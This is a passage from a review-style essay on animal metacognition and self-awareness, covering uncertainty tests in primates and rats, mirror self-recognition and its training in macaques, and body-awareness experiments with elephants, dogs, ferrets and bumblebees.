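Gorillas performed much like the other apes on the tubes task, with small differences that may reflect more sensitivity to effort or more confidence. On another task, orangutans and gorillas could search for two grapes under one of several cups or take one grape from a safe cup. They tended to take the safe grape when they lacked information. But only one orangutan and one gorilla did so when they had to choose before the memory test, so response competition may explain the success of the others. Chimpanzees did better on a task in which they had to leave the computer and walk to a food dispenser before learning whether their answer was correct. They set off more often after correct answers.

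It would be rash to rank macaques above apes on this evidence, since the macaques usually had extensive computer training.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, gave the tubes task to a free-ranging group that people had fed since 1967. The experimenter put a finger either into the baited tube alone, which revealed the food's location, or into all four tubes. The team used peanuts or less popular vegetables, and changed the height of the apparatus to make looking easier or harder. The monkeys looked more when they could not know where the food was. When looking became harder, they mainly cut back on unnecessary looks, as the apes did. Better food did not reduce their looking in the way response competition predicts. Only ten of the roughly 30 monkeys that started training finished, so the results may describe the most patient or food-motivated members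 of the group.

Capuchins show much less consistent evidence than macaques of knowing when they are uncertain. They peer into transparent tubes, and into bent tubes that could never show them the food. In one study, three of five looked less when they had seen the food being hidden. But when looking takes more effort, capuchins look less whether or not they need to. They also rarely used an "uncertain" icon in a visual task, even when wrong answers brought penalties. Yet they readily learned to use an icon for displays of intermediate density, which suggests that macaques, which do use the uncertain icon, are not just treating it as a label for a third kind of display. Capuchins may be unable to monitor their uncertainty, or they may mind losing less. They take more risks than macaques in these experiments, and they did show some confidence in their correct answers when they had to walk to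 another room for the reward.

Rats have passed some tests and failed others. Foote and Crystal's rats had to decide before a test whether to take it, and they declined more often when two lengths of noise were hard to tell apart. Nobody checked whether they would do so with new noises, so they might have learned which durations to avoid. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara (2023) trained six rats to poke their noses into a hole until a dim light came on behind them. The rats looked back about three times as often as in a control task where a change in front of them gave the same information, and they looked back less as they learned the timing. The decline might show that the rats checked only while they were unsure, but a habit of looking back could also fade because it had stopped being useful.

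### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

Miyamoto, Miyashita and colleagues temporarily deactivated parts of the frontal cortex in monkeys. The monkeys did as well as before on a memory test, but became worse at judging whether their answers were right. If confidence were just the strength of a memory, their memory should have suffered too. The team used brain imaging to find the regions involved, according to Juntendo University's *You know what you know?* (2017). The subjects were two Japanese macaques, a close relative of the rhesus, according to IFLScience's *Monkeys are aware of the unreliability of their memories*. Other researchers disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the upper side of the front of the brain, and also found that monkeys' confidence judgements suffered but their accuracy did not.

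This is a single dissociation, and it may arise because judging an answer is harder than giving one. Monkeys doing a second task at the same time also judge their confidence less well without becoming less accurate, which fits that explanation. But Washburn and colleagues found the opposite pattern. When they disrupted a rhesus monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to the brain, the monkey still declined tests appropriately. One monkey is weak evidence, but the result is hard to explain if monitoring always fails first.

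The prefrontal work is also relevant to the loophole in the betting task. Cai and colleagues found that their monkeys used their own reaction times to judge their answers only when the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted. The monkeys seem to have fallen back on slowness as a cue when they could not judge their answers in the usual way.

Monkeys with healthy brains can also misjudge their own memories. Ferrigno and colleagues found that changing the contrast of pictures in a memory test changed how confident rhesus monkeys were, but not how often they were right. Their confidence therefore depended partly on how the pictures looked, so they were not reading the strength of a memory directly. This is not a reason to deny that monkeys have metacognition, because people make similar mistakes about their own memories.

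### Being uncertain and knowing that one is uncertain

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the monkeys may be judging risk rather than their own minds, an explanation that most of these controls do not rule out. On his account, a monkey takes the safer option because a hard test looks like a bad gamble or makes it anxious. When it searches for information, it may be acting on curiosity caused by its ignorance. In each case, the monkey reacts without being aware that it lacks knowledge. Such reactions would carry over to new tests and could arise before a test as easily as after one, so neither transfer nor early choice rules them out.

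The prefrontal results are some evidence against this account, because monkeys that still remembered the answer behaved as if they were less sure of it. But Carruthers could reply that the disruption had changed how they appraised risk. A more direct control would keep the risk the same and change its source. A monkey could face one test that it is likely to fail because it has forgotten the picture, and another on which the computer withholds half the rewards at random. On both tests, it could choose to see the picture again instead of declining the test, an option Brown and colleagues have already given monkeys. A second look helps only if the monkey has forgotten, so a monkey responding only to risk should treat the two tests alike. If it asked for a second look only when it had forgotten, Carruthers could still attribute this to curiosity.

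Part of the dispute is over what counts as metacognition. Researchers distinguish a procedural form, in which feelings such as uncertainty or confidence guide behaviour, from a declarative form, in which an individual uses concepts to attribute mental states to itself. A woman who feels uneasy as she leaves the house and pats her pocket for her keys needs only the procedural form, but thinking "I don't remember picking up my keys" requires the declarative form. On this account, declarative metacognition is the same ability people use to attribute mental states to others, and it depends on language or something like it. Macaques have given no evidence of that. Subias and colleagues interpret most of their results as procedural metacognition, though others question whether a feeling that guides behaviour should count as metacognition.

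The psychologist Josef Perner asks how anyone could tell from behaviour whether an animal is only uncertain or also knows that it is uncertain. A driver who slows down in fog is uncertain about the road, but may be thinking only about the road. Similarly, a monkey that declines a test may not be thinking about itself. The prefrontal experiments suggest that macaques assess their memory through a process partly separate from memory itself, which is more than just being uncertain. But that process could guide a monkey's choices without the monkey thinking that it is uncertain.

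In Hampton's account, a monkey might assess its memory by trying to recall the picture and noticing how vivid the memory is, or by trying to recall the occasion when it saw the picture. It might also have something like a flag that signals that a memory is present but reveals nothing about its content. Any of these would be private, in that no onlooker could use it, and Hampton (2019) maintains that some animal metacognition does appear to rest on introspection. Such a flag would be enough to produce his 2001 results, though, and it would not require the monkey to have any idea of itself as the one who has forgotten.

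There is good evidence that macaques monitor and control their own memory and perception. Whether they are aware of themselves as uncertain is still disputed, and what their failure on the mirror test shows depends on the answer. If macaques only have feelings that guide their choices, Gallup could accept all these results and still deny that they are self-aware, because he held that self-awareness requires awareness of one's own experiences. If they know that they are uncertain, they have the awareness that he thought the mirror test detected.

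## Why do macaques fail the mirror test, and what does training them to pass it show?

Macaques can often tell when they are about to get a question wrong, but they seem unable to recognise themselves in a mirror without training. Gallup gave his macaques at most three weeks with a mirror, and later researchers tried much harder. Anderson and Gallup (2015), in *Mirror self-recognition*, list mirrors that were provided from birth, left in place for years, portable, set at angles, or placed to show the monkeys their companions as well as themselves. They think no monkey of any species has given convincing, repeatable evidence of recognising itself without training. Gallup has defended that conclusion since 1970, and most critics of his interpretation agree that untrained macaques fail the mark test.

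Macaques gradually threaten their reflections less and eventually pay them little attention, but this habituation doesn't last. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) describes two rhesus monkeys with years of mirror experience whose mirror faced away from the cage for several days. When the experimenters turned it back, both monkeys reacted to their reflections as if to strangers. By contrast, two young chimpanzees still recognised themselves after a year without mirrors.

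Macaques understand mirrors well enough to find things with them. In one experiment, macaques that saw the reflection of an object hanging above them reached up for the object. They do much worse when the thing in the mirror is part of themselves. Menzel and colleagues asked chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys to find food behind a barrier by watching the reflection of their own hand. The chimpanzees did this easily. The rhesus monkeys failed, and they threatened the reflected hand when they saw it approach the food.

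Making the mark more attractive does not seem to help much either. When experimenters marked marmosets' heads with chocolate, some of the monkeys tried to lick it off the mirror.

### A laser pointer and 112 baboons

Most of these experiments involved a handful of captive animals. *Wild recognition* (2025) reports a much larger one on two troops of wild chacma baboons, close relatives of macaques, in Namibia. The team fixed mirrors about half a metre square near the troops' drinking places and let the animals look at them freely. An experimenter standing five to ten metres away then shone a laser dot on a baboon for up to 90 seconds and filmed what it did.

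The team ran 361 tests on 112 baboons. In 123 tests, the dot was on a hand or foot, where the baboon could see it directly. The baboons touched it in 64.2% of these tests, so they were interested in dots. In 103 tests, the dot was on the cheek or ear of a baboon that was not facing a mirror, to measure how often baboons would touch the spot by chance or because they felt something. They touched it once. In the remaining 135 tests, on 51 baboons, the dot was on the cheek or ear of a baboon looking into a mirror, and they again touched it only once.

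This is good evidence that indifference to the mark does not explain the failures, but weaker evidence that baboons cannot recognise themselves, because they had spent so little time with the mirrors. Based on footage from the camera at one of the mirrors, the median exposure before a mirror test was 15 minutes and the longest was 200. Gallup's chimpanzees had ten days with their mirrors. Wild chimpanzees with access to a large mirror for three years showed no sign of self-recognition, so a wild ape might fail this test too. The team also did not check whether the dot was visible in the mirror from every angle.

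The baboons did seem to understand reflections of other things. Some startled when they saw a higher-ranking animal behind them in the mirror, then looked over their shoulders. They may have heard it coming, but the behaviour fits with how captive macaques use mirrors to find hidden objects.

### Monkeys with head implants

The main claim that rhesus monkeys can recognise themselves without training came from Luis Populin's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which kept macaques for brain and eye-movement research. Each monkey had a block of blue acrylic screwed to its skull, and their cages had small mirrors to keep them occupied. According to Schipani's *Are monkeys self-aware?*, the graduate student Abigail Rajala noticed one monkey using his mirror to groom himself, particularly around the implant.

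Rajala and her colleagues gave the mark test to this monkey and another that did the same thing, and both failed. A video published with *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* shows a monkey adjusting his mirror and grooming around his implant while a green test mark is still on his cheek.

The team then compared how five implanted males behaved with a mirror and with the same mirror covered in black plastic. They filmed the monkeys before anyone cleaned the skin around the implants, in case the cleaning made it itch. The monkeys touched their genitals or the area around the implant nearly ten times as often when they could see themselves. After the team introduced a larger mirror, social responses almost disappeared by the second one-hour session. All five monkeys used the mirrors to look at parts of their bodies they could not see directly. Rajala's team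 proposed that the implant was a "super mark", conspicuous enough to make a monkey examine itself when a spot of dye would not.

Gallup answers, as Schipani reports, that a mark that interests monkeys on the arm should also interest them on the face. He and Anderson also objected that a monkey can feel a block screwed into its skull, so it does not need a mirror to know the block is there. Populin replied that an itch would make the monkeys touch the implant just as often with the mirror covered. His reply rules out touch alone as the explanation, but not touch combined with sight. De Waal had the same concern about the wrasse.

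Anderson and Gallup suggested that a macaque able to reach for an object hanging over its head could also reach for one attached to its head. But this cannot explain why the monkeys looked at their genitals. Macaques turn their rumps to each other as a social signal, so the monkeys could have been directing some of this behavior at an imagined companion. That explains less well why one monkey looked over his shoulder into the mirror, reached between his legs and pushed his genitals into view.

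Anderson and Gallup proposed removing the implants, letting the wounds heal and giving the monkeys an ordinary mark test. Schipani reports that monkeys whose implants came out stopped touching their heads but went on inspecting their genitals, which is suggestive but isn't a mark test. The people who scored the videos also knew the hypothesis, and the team left out a sixth implanted monkey because he took no interest in the mirror. The study makes a reasonable case that some macaques can use a mirror to inspect their own bodies, but the case would be much stronger if the monkeys had not been able to feel the implants they were grooming around.

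### Teaching monkeys with a light they could feel

Neng Gong's team at the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai set out to teach macaques that they can feel on themselves something they see on the monkey in the mirror, which an implant might teach them by accident. Liangtang Chang and colleagues described the result in *Mirror-Induced Self-Directed Behaviors in Rhesus Monkeys after Visual-Somatosensory Training* (2015).

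The researchers sat each of seven monkeys in a chair facing a mirror and shone a laser on its face, strong enough to irritate the skin. The monkey felt the irritation and saw a red spot in the same place on its reflection. If it touched the spot, it got food. Once it did this reliably, the researchers used a weaker light that it could not feel, so that only the mirror showed where to touch. They also tried odourless dye, and a virtual mark added to a video image of the monkey's face. Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), in *Commentary*, report that training took 12 to 38 days and that the success rate was up to 95%. They add that the monkeys kept touching the spots after both the heat and the food had stopped.

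The team then watched the monkeys in their home cages. Five of the seven touched marks on their faces or ears and then looked at or sniffed their fingers, as Gallup's chimpanzees had. They also used the mirror, without being trained to, to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Four control monkeys of similar age got used to the mirror but were not trained. None passed a mark test or used the mirror to explore its own body.

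According to the Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Can Learn to See Themselves in the Mirror* (2015), the monkey brain has the "hardware" for self-recognition but needs training to acquire the "software". Anderson and Gallup called the result a "trained simulation". Unlike Gallup's chimpanzees, these monkeys had earned food for touching marks over thousands of trials.

Anderson and Gallup also pointed out that the trained monkeys touched laser dots on the cage wall as readily as dots on their own bodies, and took this to mean that the monkeys treated their bodies as just another part of the environment. That interpretation seems unfair, because a monkey that touches the wall when the dot is on the wall, and its face when the dot is on its face, has at least worked out where each dot is. But the monkeys' readiness to touch the wall does suggest that they touched dots because they had been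 rewarded for it.

After being trained to touch lights, the macaques also groomed under their chins and inspected their genitals in the mirror. This untrained behaviour is harder to dismiss. The four controls did not do it, and *Wild recognition* argues that the training cannot explain it. Anderson and Gallup considered it simpler and more stereotyped than chimpanzees' varied inspections of their mouths and other hidden parts, which may be true.

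### Teaching them with a light on a board

In the team's previous experiment, the monkeys had earned food for touching their own faces. The next experiment removed this problem, which was the most obvious one. In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys after learning precise visual-proprioceptive association*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained monkeys to connect what they saw in the mirror with proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are without looking at them.

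Liu and colleagues placed three monkeys in front of a mirror and held their heads still. They shone a harmless laser dot on a board beside each monkey, where it could see the dot only in the mirror. To get food, the monkey had to put its hand exactly on the dot, so it had to learn which felt position of its arm matched which place in the mirror. Liu and colleagues report that this learning took two to four weeks.

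Then the team moved the dot to each monkey's face, where it had never appeared during training. All three monkeys touched the right spot. They also passed the standard mark test, which uses dye, both in the chair and in their home cages, where they again used the mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Untrained control monkeys did not. The Institute of Neuroscience's *Monkeys Spontaneously Show Mirror Self-Recognition after Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (2017) concludes that animals may fail the mark test because they cannot connect what they see in the mirror with where they feel things on their bodies, even if they are aware of their own bodies.

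Passing the mark test after training doesn't alone show that a monkey recognises itself. A monkey that has learned to touch any dot it sees in a mirror could find one on its own face without knowing whose face it is. What the monkeys did unprompted is better evidence. In Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware might not actually work*, Annika Paukner, who studied monkeys at the US National Institutes of Health and was not involved in the research, called the paper the most convincing she had seen because of this untrained behaviour. She was not sure that the monkeys' sense of themselves had changed, and thought it more likely that they had come to understand mirrors better.

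Paukner also noticed that the team had kept training the monkeys for about two weeks after they reached 100% accuracy. This may explain why seemingly similar training had produced a weaker result earlier. Experimenters had taught two pig-tailed macaques to reach for food that they could see only in a mirror. On the mark test that followed, one scratched the mark on its chest once, and the other ignored its mark. The Shanghai monkeys may have passed because their training was longer and more precise, or because they had learned to touch dots rather than reach for food. The published comparisons do not separate these possibilities.

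### A monkey trained without rewards for touching

Bretas, Taoka and colleagues (2021), a team in Japan, wanted to record from neurons during self-recognition. For *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, they sat one female Japanese macaque in front of a full-length mirror for two weeks. An experimenter gently touched her and moved her limbs while she watched. She got a little food to keep her calm, but never for touching herself. At the end, she repeatedly touched laser dots that she could see only in the mirror, and groomed parts of her body that she could not see without it.

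The team then recorded from 822 neurons in the secondary somatosensory cortex, a region that combines touch signals from large parts of the body and also responds to some sights. Of these, 124 responded to something the monkey saw, and 36 of those responded to things she saw in the mirror. Most of the 36 were tuned to places on or near her body that she couldn't see directly. Some neurons responded to the reflected body much as they did to the body seen directly, although the two views are very different.

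Bretas and colleagues caution that such responses do not show that the monkey was consciously aware of herself. They also did not record before she had learned about the mirror, so nobody knows whether the responses were new, and she was only one monkey. But her behaviour is the best evidence against the idea that macaques pass only because they have been rewarded for touching spots, and it comes from outside the Shanghai laboratory.

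### The pigeons

Training had raised doubts about the mark test long before anyone trained macaques to pass it. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner, the best-known advocate of explaining behaviour by past rewards, tried to show that a pigeon could pass. Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness* describes how they trained three birds for ten days. They first rewarded the pigeons for pecking at blue dots they could see on their own bodies, and separately taught the birds to use a mirror to find things they could not see directly.

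For the test, each pigeon wore a bib and had a blue dot on its body just below the bib's edge. A bird standing upright could see the dot in the mirror, but when it bent its head to look at the dot directly, the bib covered it. The pigeons pecked at the part of the bib that hid the dot. The experimenters had taught them the two skills this required separately, but had not taught them to combine them.

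*Self recognition in pigeons revisited* notes that some researchers could not confirm the pigeon result. Even if the result is sound, few people think it shows that pigeons have a concept of themselves, and the experiment was meant to show that passing the test doesn't require one. In *Self Concept and Other Daemons*, Epstein (1986) treated touching a mark at a mirror and pointing to one's own photograph as behaviours that people learn haphazardly over years, which makes them hard to trace to particular rewards.

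The pigeon results are a reason for caution about the macaques, because the Shanghai training also built up a pass from rewarded parts. But unlike the pigeons, the Japanese macaque passed without rewards for touching, and the trained macaques used mirrors for things nobody had taught them. If a trained pigeon had used a mirror outside the test to preen the back of its neck, Skinner's argument would have been much harder to make.

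### What did the training change?

The macaques may have learned only to touch their own face where they see a spot on the face of a monkey in front of them. If so, a trained monkey should touch its own clean face when it sees a marked monkey through a window. The Shanghai team came close to testing this in 2017, in an experiment described by Liu and colleagues. The team put a trained monkey and an untrained one on either side of a partition that could be clear glass or a mirror. The two behaved socially when the partition was glass, but only the trained monkey touched itself when it was a mirror. The most informative version would mark only the neighbour, as Kohda's group tried to do in its photograph experiment with wrasses.

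Anderson and Gallup proposed another good check, removing the mirror for a while and seeing whether the trained monkeys threaten their reflections when it comes back. If they did, it would be hard to argue that they had understood whose reflection it was.

Another possibility, and the Shanghai team's view, is that the monkeys already had a sense of their own bodies and lacked only the connection between that sense and the figure in the mirror. If so, any experience that matches what a monkey sees with what it feels should work, whether or not it involves food, and the monkey should then use the mirror for its own purposes. Training a monkey to touch marks should not be enough by itself. There is some evidence for this last prediction. Capuchins trained to touch marks that they could see directly on their bodies still ignored marks on their faces that they could see only in a mirror.

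The most ambitious claim would be that training gave the monkeys a form of self-awareness they had lacked. Supporting it would require finding a change unrelated to mirrors. Anderson and Gallup reasonably ask whether trained monkeys also show empathy, consolation or an understanding of what others see. It would be remarkable if they did better than untrained monkeys on a perspective-taking task that neither group had practised, but nobody appears to have made this comparison.

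Anderson and Gallup also suggested giving the trained monkeys Menzel's task, in which rhesus monkeys had threatened their own hands. This would be a fair test of the monkeys trained in 2015, which had learned to touch their faces. It would show much less about those trained in 2017, because guiding a hand by its reflection is close to what they had practised for weeks.

The missing connection is the best explanation of the results so far. It accounts for the untrained grooming and the Japanese macaque's results without assuming that two weeks in front of a mirror created a sense of self from nothing. But the evidence comes from eleven trained monkeys, ten of them in one laboratory. If this explanation holds up, the macaque's usual failure is not good evidence that it lacks bodily self-awareness. Passing after training also would not show that a macaque is aware of its own experiences.

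None of the training experiments has identified what stops macaques from learning on their own to connect the movements they see in a mirror with the movements they feel. A macaque that lives with a mirror sees and feels itself move at the same moment, thousands of times a day, for years. That experience should teach it the connection, and chimpanzees seem to need only a few days of it.

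## Which animals take account of their own bodies but fail the mirror test?

Macaques seem to have trouble connecting the body they feel with the one they see in a mirror. Researchers can avoid that problem by testing, without a mirror, whether an animal takes its own size or weight into account when it acts. Dogs do well on such tests but have failed the mirror mark test, so they are the clearest case of bodily self-awareness without mirror self-recognition. Elephants, ferrets and bumblebees also take their own bodies into account, but the evidence from mirror tests of these species is mixed, limited or absent.

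### Stepping off the mat

The body-as-obstacle task grew out of an observation by the psychologist Jean Piaget. An adult asks a toddler to hand over the blanket she is sitting on. Children younger than about 18 to 24 months stay where they are and eventually give up. In a later version, a child tries to push a shopping cart with a mat attached to the back. She has to stand on the mat to reach the handle, but the cart won't move until she steps off. Children begin to solve these problems at about the age they begin to pass the mark test. Moore and colleagues found that children who solved the cart task more efficiently also tended to pass the mark test, even after allowing for age.

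*Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* (Dale and Plotnik, 2017) adapted the task for 12 Asian elephants. Each elephant walked onto a rubber mat, picked up a stick and passed it to a person in front of it. In the test, a rope joined the stick to the mat, so the elephant had to step off the mat before it could hand over the stick. In one control, the stick was not tied to the mat. In another, an experimenter tugged on the mat while the elephant passed the stick sideways, which it could do without moving, to check whether elephants stepped off just because they disliked the mat moving under their feet.

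The elephants got off the mat in an average of 42.3 of 48 test trials, compared with 3.3 when the stick was loose and 12.1 when the experimenter tugged. Half of them succeeded on their first test trial, so not all of them needed practice.

An elephant might still step off to get a better pull on a stick that won't move, without realising that its own weight is the problem. To check this, Dale and Plotnik would have had to fasten the stick to something else too heavy for an elephant to lift, but they could not find anything heavy enough.

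Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, ran this control with dogs. They recruited 54 pet dogs, seeking ones that would already hand an unfamiliar object to their owners, and 32 completed every condition. Each dog stood on a mat with a toy at its edge, fastened to either the mat or the ground. The dog could not see which. On the first trial, 27 of the 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, compared with 14 when it was attached to the ground. When an experimenter tugged the mat under the dogs' paws, only five of 49 left it, and the team excluded those five from the later tests.

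This is better evidence than the elephants provided, but the comparison isn't perfectly fair. A dog with its teeth in a toy fixed to the ground can move the toy only about five centimetres, so it may stay on the mat because it is holding on. The team also measured how soon each dog took its hind feet off the mat, which the fastening did not prevent. Over all four trials, the dogs did this sooner when the toy was attached to the mat, but the difference was not significant on the first trial alone, so some of it may have come from learning.

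Every dog also pulled at the toy first, and so felt the mat lift under its paws. The dogs might have stepped off in response to pulling and lifting together, without taking their own weight into account. The tugging control does not rule this out because the dogs weren't pulling on anything. In a better control, an experimenter would tug the mat while the dog pulled at a toy fixed to the ground. If dogs stepped off then too, the case for bodily self-awareness would be much weaker.

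Lenkei and colleagues cite earlier work in which dogs failed the mark test, and attribute this to the test's reliance on vision. Results for elephants are mixed. In 1989 Daniel Povinelli found no self-recognition in Asian elephants, although they used a mirror to find hidden food. In 2006 Plotnik, de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a much larger mirror. They painted a visible mark on one side of each elephant's head and a colourless one on the other. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible mark with her trunk. The other two did not, but they may not have cared about the mark, since elephants regularly cover themselves in mud and dust.

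One success in three is not enough to show that elephants in general recognise themselves, but it would be wrong to list them as a species that fails the mirror test. The mat experiment used different elephants, so we can't tell from these studies whether an elephant that fails with a mirror would step off a mat.

### Judging a hole before reaching it

In *That dog won't fit*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2019) measured each dog and sized an opening in a partition accordingly. A person on the far side called the dog, and the team timed how long it took to arrive.

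In the first experiment, 32 dogs had 12 trials with holes that were either their full shoulder height or a third of it. They took longer to reach the small holes. They then saw a hole two-thirds of their shoulder height, which they could still get through, and took an intermediate time to reach it. But animals that have learned to respond differently to two things often respond in an intermediate way to something in between, so the dogs could have done this without knowing their own size.

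The second experiment is more convincing. The team shrank the hole from trial to trial until each of 42 dogs no longer went through, then enlarged it by one step. The dogs were slower to reach the hole that was too small, although they had just got through the previous one, and 19 of them did not try it. After the team enlarged the hole, only six did not try. But the dogs approached the enlarged hole as slowly as the one that had been too small, so their speed depended partly on what had just happened to them.

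A third experiment compared 17 long-legged dogs with 18 short-legged ones. The hole was tall and narrow for three trials, and then the team turned it on its side. The team judged that short-legged dogs could still get through comfortably, while long-legged dogs would find it awkward. If the dogs were comparing the hole with their own bodies, only the long-legged ones should have slowed down, but both groups did. The team suggests that the change surprised them. That is plausible, but if so, the experiment provides no evidence that the dogs were using their own height.

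In *Body Awareness Does Not Need a Pedigree*, Dobos and Pongrácz (2025) put a reward behind a transparent fence. Mixed-breed dogs could reach it by walking around the fence or going through an opening. The researchers report that the dogs took their own size into account when choosing a route. Dogs that paid close attention to a person walking around the fence were more likely to walk around it too, even when the opening was large.

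Six male ferrets performed most accurately. Khvatov, Sokolov and Kharitonov (2023), in *Ferrets (Mustela furo) Are Aware of Their Dimensions*, put three holes in a partition between each ferret and some food. When all three were big enough, the ferrets mostly took the middle one, which was on the shortest route, regardless of size. In the main test, only one hole was big enough, a circle or square seven centimetres across. The other two were slots 25 centimetres long and 2.5 centimetres wide, which had a larger area but were too narrow for a ferret.

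Each of the six ferrets had 24 of these trials. They put their noses into the right hole first in 140 of the 144 trials, and all six were right on their first trial. In other trials they used long holes seven centimetres wide and avoided compact ones only four centimetres wide, so they had not simply learned to prefer compact holes to long ones.

Ferrets have not been tested well enough to count as a clear case of failing the mirror test either. Khvatov and colleagues describe an earlier mirror study of six ferrets as promising, but it still needs a follow-up.

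### Does an animal need to know its size to fit through a gap?

Bumblebees also adjust their flight to fit through gaps. Ravi, Siesenop and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees perceive the spatial layout of their environment*, studied how bees of different sizes flew through narrow gaps. A bee's body is half as long as its wingspan, so it takes up less room flying sideways. The bees turned and went through sideways when the gap was narrow relative to their own wingspan. A review, *Optic flow based spatial vision in insects*, describes how bees first slow down and move from side to side in front of a gap, which makes its edges move across their field of view and gives them information about the space. Nobody appears to have given bumblebees a proper mark test.

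The main objection to all these experiments is that an animal could fit its movements to its body through ordinary motor control, without representing itself. William Warren, who co-wrote the bee study, explains in *Information Is Where You Find It* how this could work in people. Suppose a woman's eyes are 160 centimetres above level ground and she is looking at a gap 80 centimetres wide. The horizon is level with her eyes, so the bottom of the gap is 160 centimetres below it. From any distance, the gap looks half as wide as the distance from its base to the horizon, so she can see its width in units of her own eye height.

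People turn their shoulders when a gap is narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. A woman with shoulders 40 centimetres wide should therefore turn when a gap is narrower than 52 centimetres, which is about a third of her eye height. She could do this by turning whenever a gap looked narrower than a third of her eye height, without separately estimating the width of the gap or her shoulders. A flying bee must get its information in some other way, but the example shows how an animal can match its movements to its body without thinking about its body.

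In *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, Khvatov (2026) proposes criteria for telling self-representation from this kind of control. The relevant feature of the body should be measurable and vary between individuals or trials. Before committing itself, the animal should make a choice that depends on how that feature relates to the obstacle, such as how wide the animal is compared with the hole. The case for self-representation is stronger if the animal first inspects the obstacle or hesitates, and if it copes with new arrangements. Researchers should also rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for large holes or learning from failed attempts.

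The ferret experiment meets some of these criteria very well. The ferrets chose a hole before trying to squeeze through, chose correctly on the first test trial, and coped with changes in the holes' shapes and positions. They did not just pick the largest hole. The experimenter was out of the room and so could not give them cues. The ferrets did little visible checking before they went in, but an easy decision might not require any.

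However, the experiment does not meet the first of Khvatov's criteria, because the team used the same hole sizes for all six ferrets. A ferret that had learned to avoid holes narrower than about six centimetres would have done as well as one that knew its own width. By Khvatov's criteria, the ferrets' near-perfect scores are therefore suggestive rather than strong evidence. Testing female ferrets, which are considerably smaller than males, on the same holes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

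Even that would not be conclusive, because each animal might have learned from years of getting stuck which holes to avoid, and a small animal would have learned to avoid smaller ones. The same objection applies to the dogs, even though their holes matched their sizes. Lenkei and colleagues reply that a dog must learn its size somehow and can then use this knowledge on holes it has never seen. That is reasonable, but the dogs could also have succeeded with new holes by using what they had learned about similar ones.

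A more direct test would change the animal's body. Experimenters could let a dog get used to wearing a padded vest in an open room, then show it a hole that it used to fit through. A dog that knew how wide it had become should hesitate before reaching the hole, while one that only knew about holes would try to go through. But a dog that tried and failed might only need practice at judging gaps in the vest. Warren notes that people may also need to recalibrate after putting on a backpack.

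Khvatov acknowledges that the boundary between self-representation and well-adjusted movement is still unsettled. The bees' behaviour depends on individual body size, which meets the requirement that the ferret experiment missed, but a rule built into their flight control might be enough to explain it. The dogs' mat task is harder to explain this way, since a dog has to leave the spot where it is pulling to free the toy. However, all the dogs pulled first, and Khvatov counts corrections made after feeling resistance as weaker evidence than moving out of the way beforehand.

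### A mirror for the nose

Dogs may know something about their own bodies but fail the mark test because they care more about smells than appearances. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz tried to give them an equivalent test, in which an added smell was meant to work like the mark. According to Lenkei and colleagues' 2019 paper, she offered dogs canisters containing their own urine, other dogs' urine, or their own urine with another smell added. The dogs sniffed other dogs' urine for longer than their own, and their own for longer when it had an added smell.

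A dog might sniff the altered sample for longer only because it is new or more complex. Lenkei and colleagues also point out that the test doesn't involve the dog's body. A dog that recognised the altered smell as its own should go on to sniff itself.

Horowitz's result shows that dogs notice when a familiar smell has changed, but not that they recognise the smell as their own. Khvatov's criteria require comparing a dog's altered scent with the altered scents of other dogs, including dogs it knows. Suppose Rex lives with another dog, Bella, and smells her every day. If aniseed in Bella's urine interests him as much as aniseed in his own, he is probably responding to a change in a familiar smell. If only his own altered scent holds his attention, and he then sniffs himself, it would be much more reasonable to conclude that he recognises himself by smell.

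## Did climbing shape self-recognition in great apes, and why do gorillas vary so much?

Dogs and elephants seem to take their own weight into account when they step off a mat. An orangutan has to account for its weight whenever it crosses from one tree to another, and a mistake could kill it. Povinelli and Cant (1995) proposed in *Arboreal Clambering and the Evolution of Self-Conception* that this danger gave the ancestor of great apes and humans a concept of itself. Their hypothesis would explain why great apes can recognise themselves in mirrors while untrained monkeys can't. Gorillas complicate this explanation because a few seem to have passed the mark test but most have not.

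### From breaking branches to a concept of self

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and the anthropologist John Cant spent field seasons in 1989 and 1991 documenting how primates move through the forests of northern Sumatra. Wright's *The Tarzan Syndrome* describes how their hypothesis came out of that work.

The argument starts with the orangutan's weight, which can exceed 80 kilograms in an adult male, so that branches and even trunks bend under him and a fall can be fatal. A monkey can jump onto the end of a branch and hold on when it bends. An orangutan might instead hold a vine with one hand and a branch with the other, brace a foot against a trunk, and shift its weight until the tree sways close enough to the next one. Cant called this slow, deliberate movement clambering. He often saw an orangutan start one action, stop as if making up its mind, and then do another.

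Jean Piaget thought that infants become aware of their own actions when those actions fail to have the intended effect. Povinelli and Cant suggested that something similar happened in evolution. The common ancestor of great apes and humans probably weighed at least three times as much as the heaviest tree-living monkey, so a small stock of habitual movements would often have failed. Over millions of years, the apes that survived would have been those that could work out why a branch had broken. To do that, an ape has to represent its own body as a cause of what happens around it.

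An ape that can think of itself as a cause can make sense of a mirror. It notices that it is causing the movements of the ape in the mirror, and once it understands that it causes all of them, it recognises that ape as itself. Povinelli did not claim that orangutans think about their past or wonder about their fate.

He preferred this account to the popular idea that self-awareness evolved to help primates deal with one another. He pointed out that monkeys have fairly complex social lives but fail the mark test, while orangutans are among the most solitary primates and pass it.

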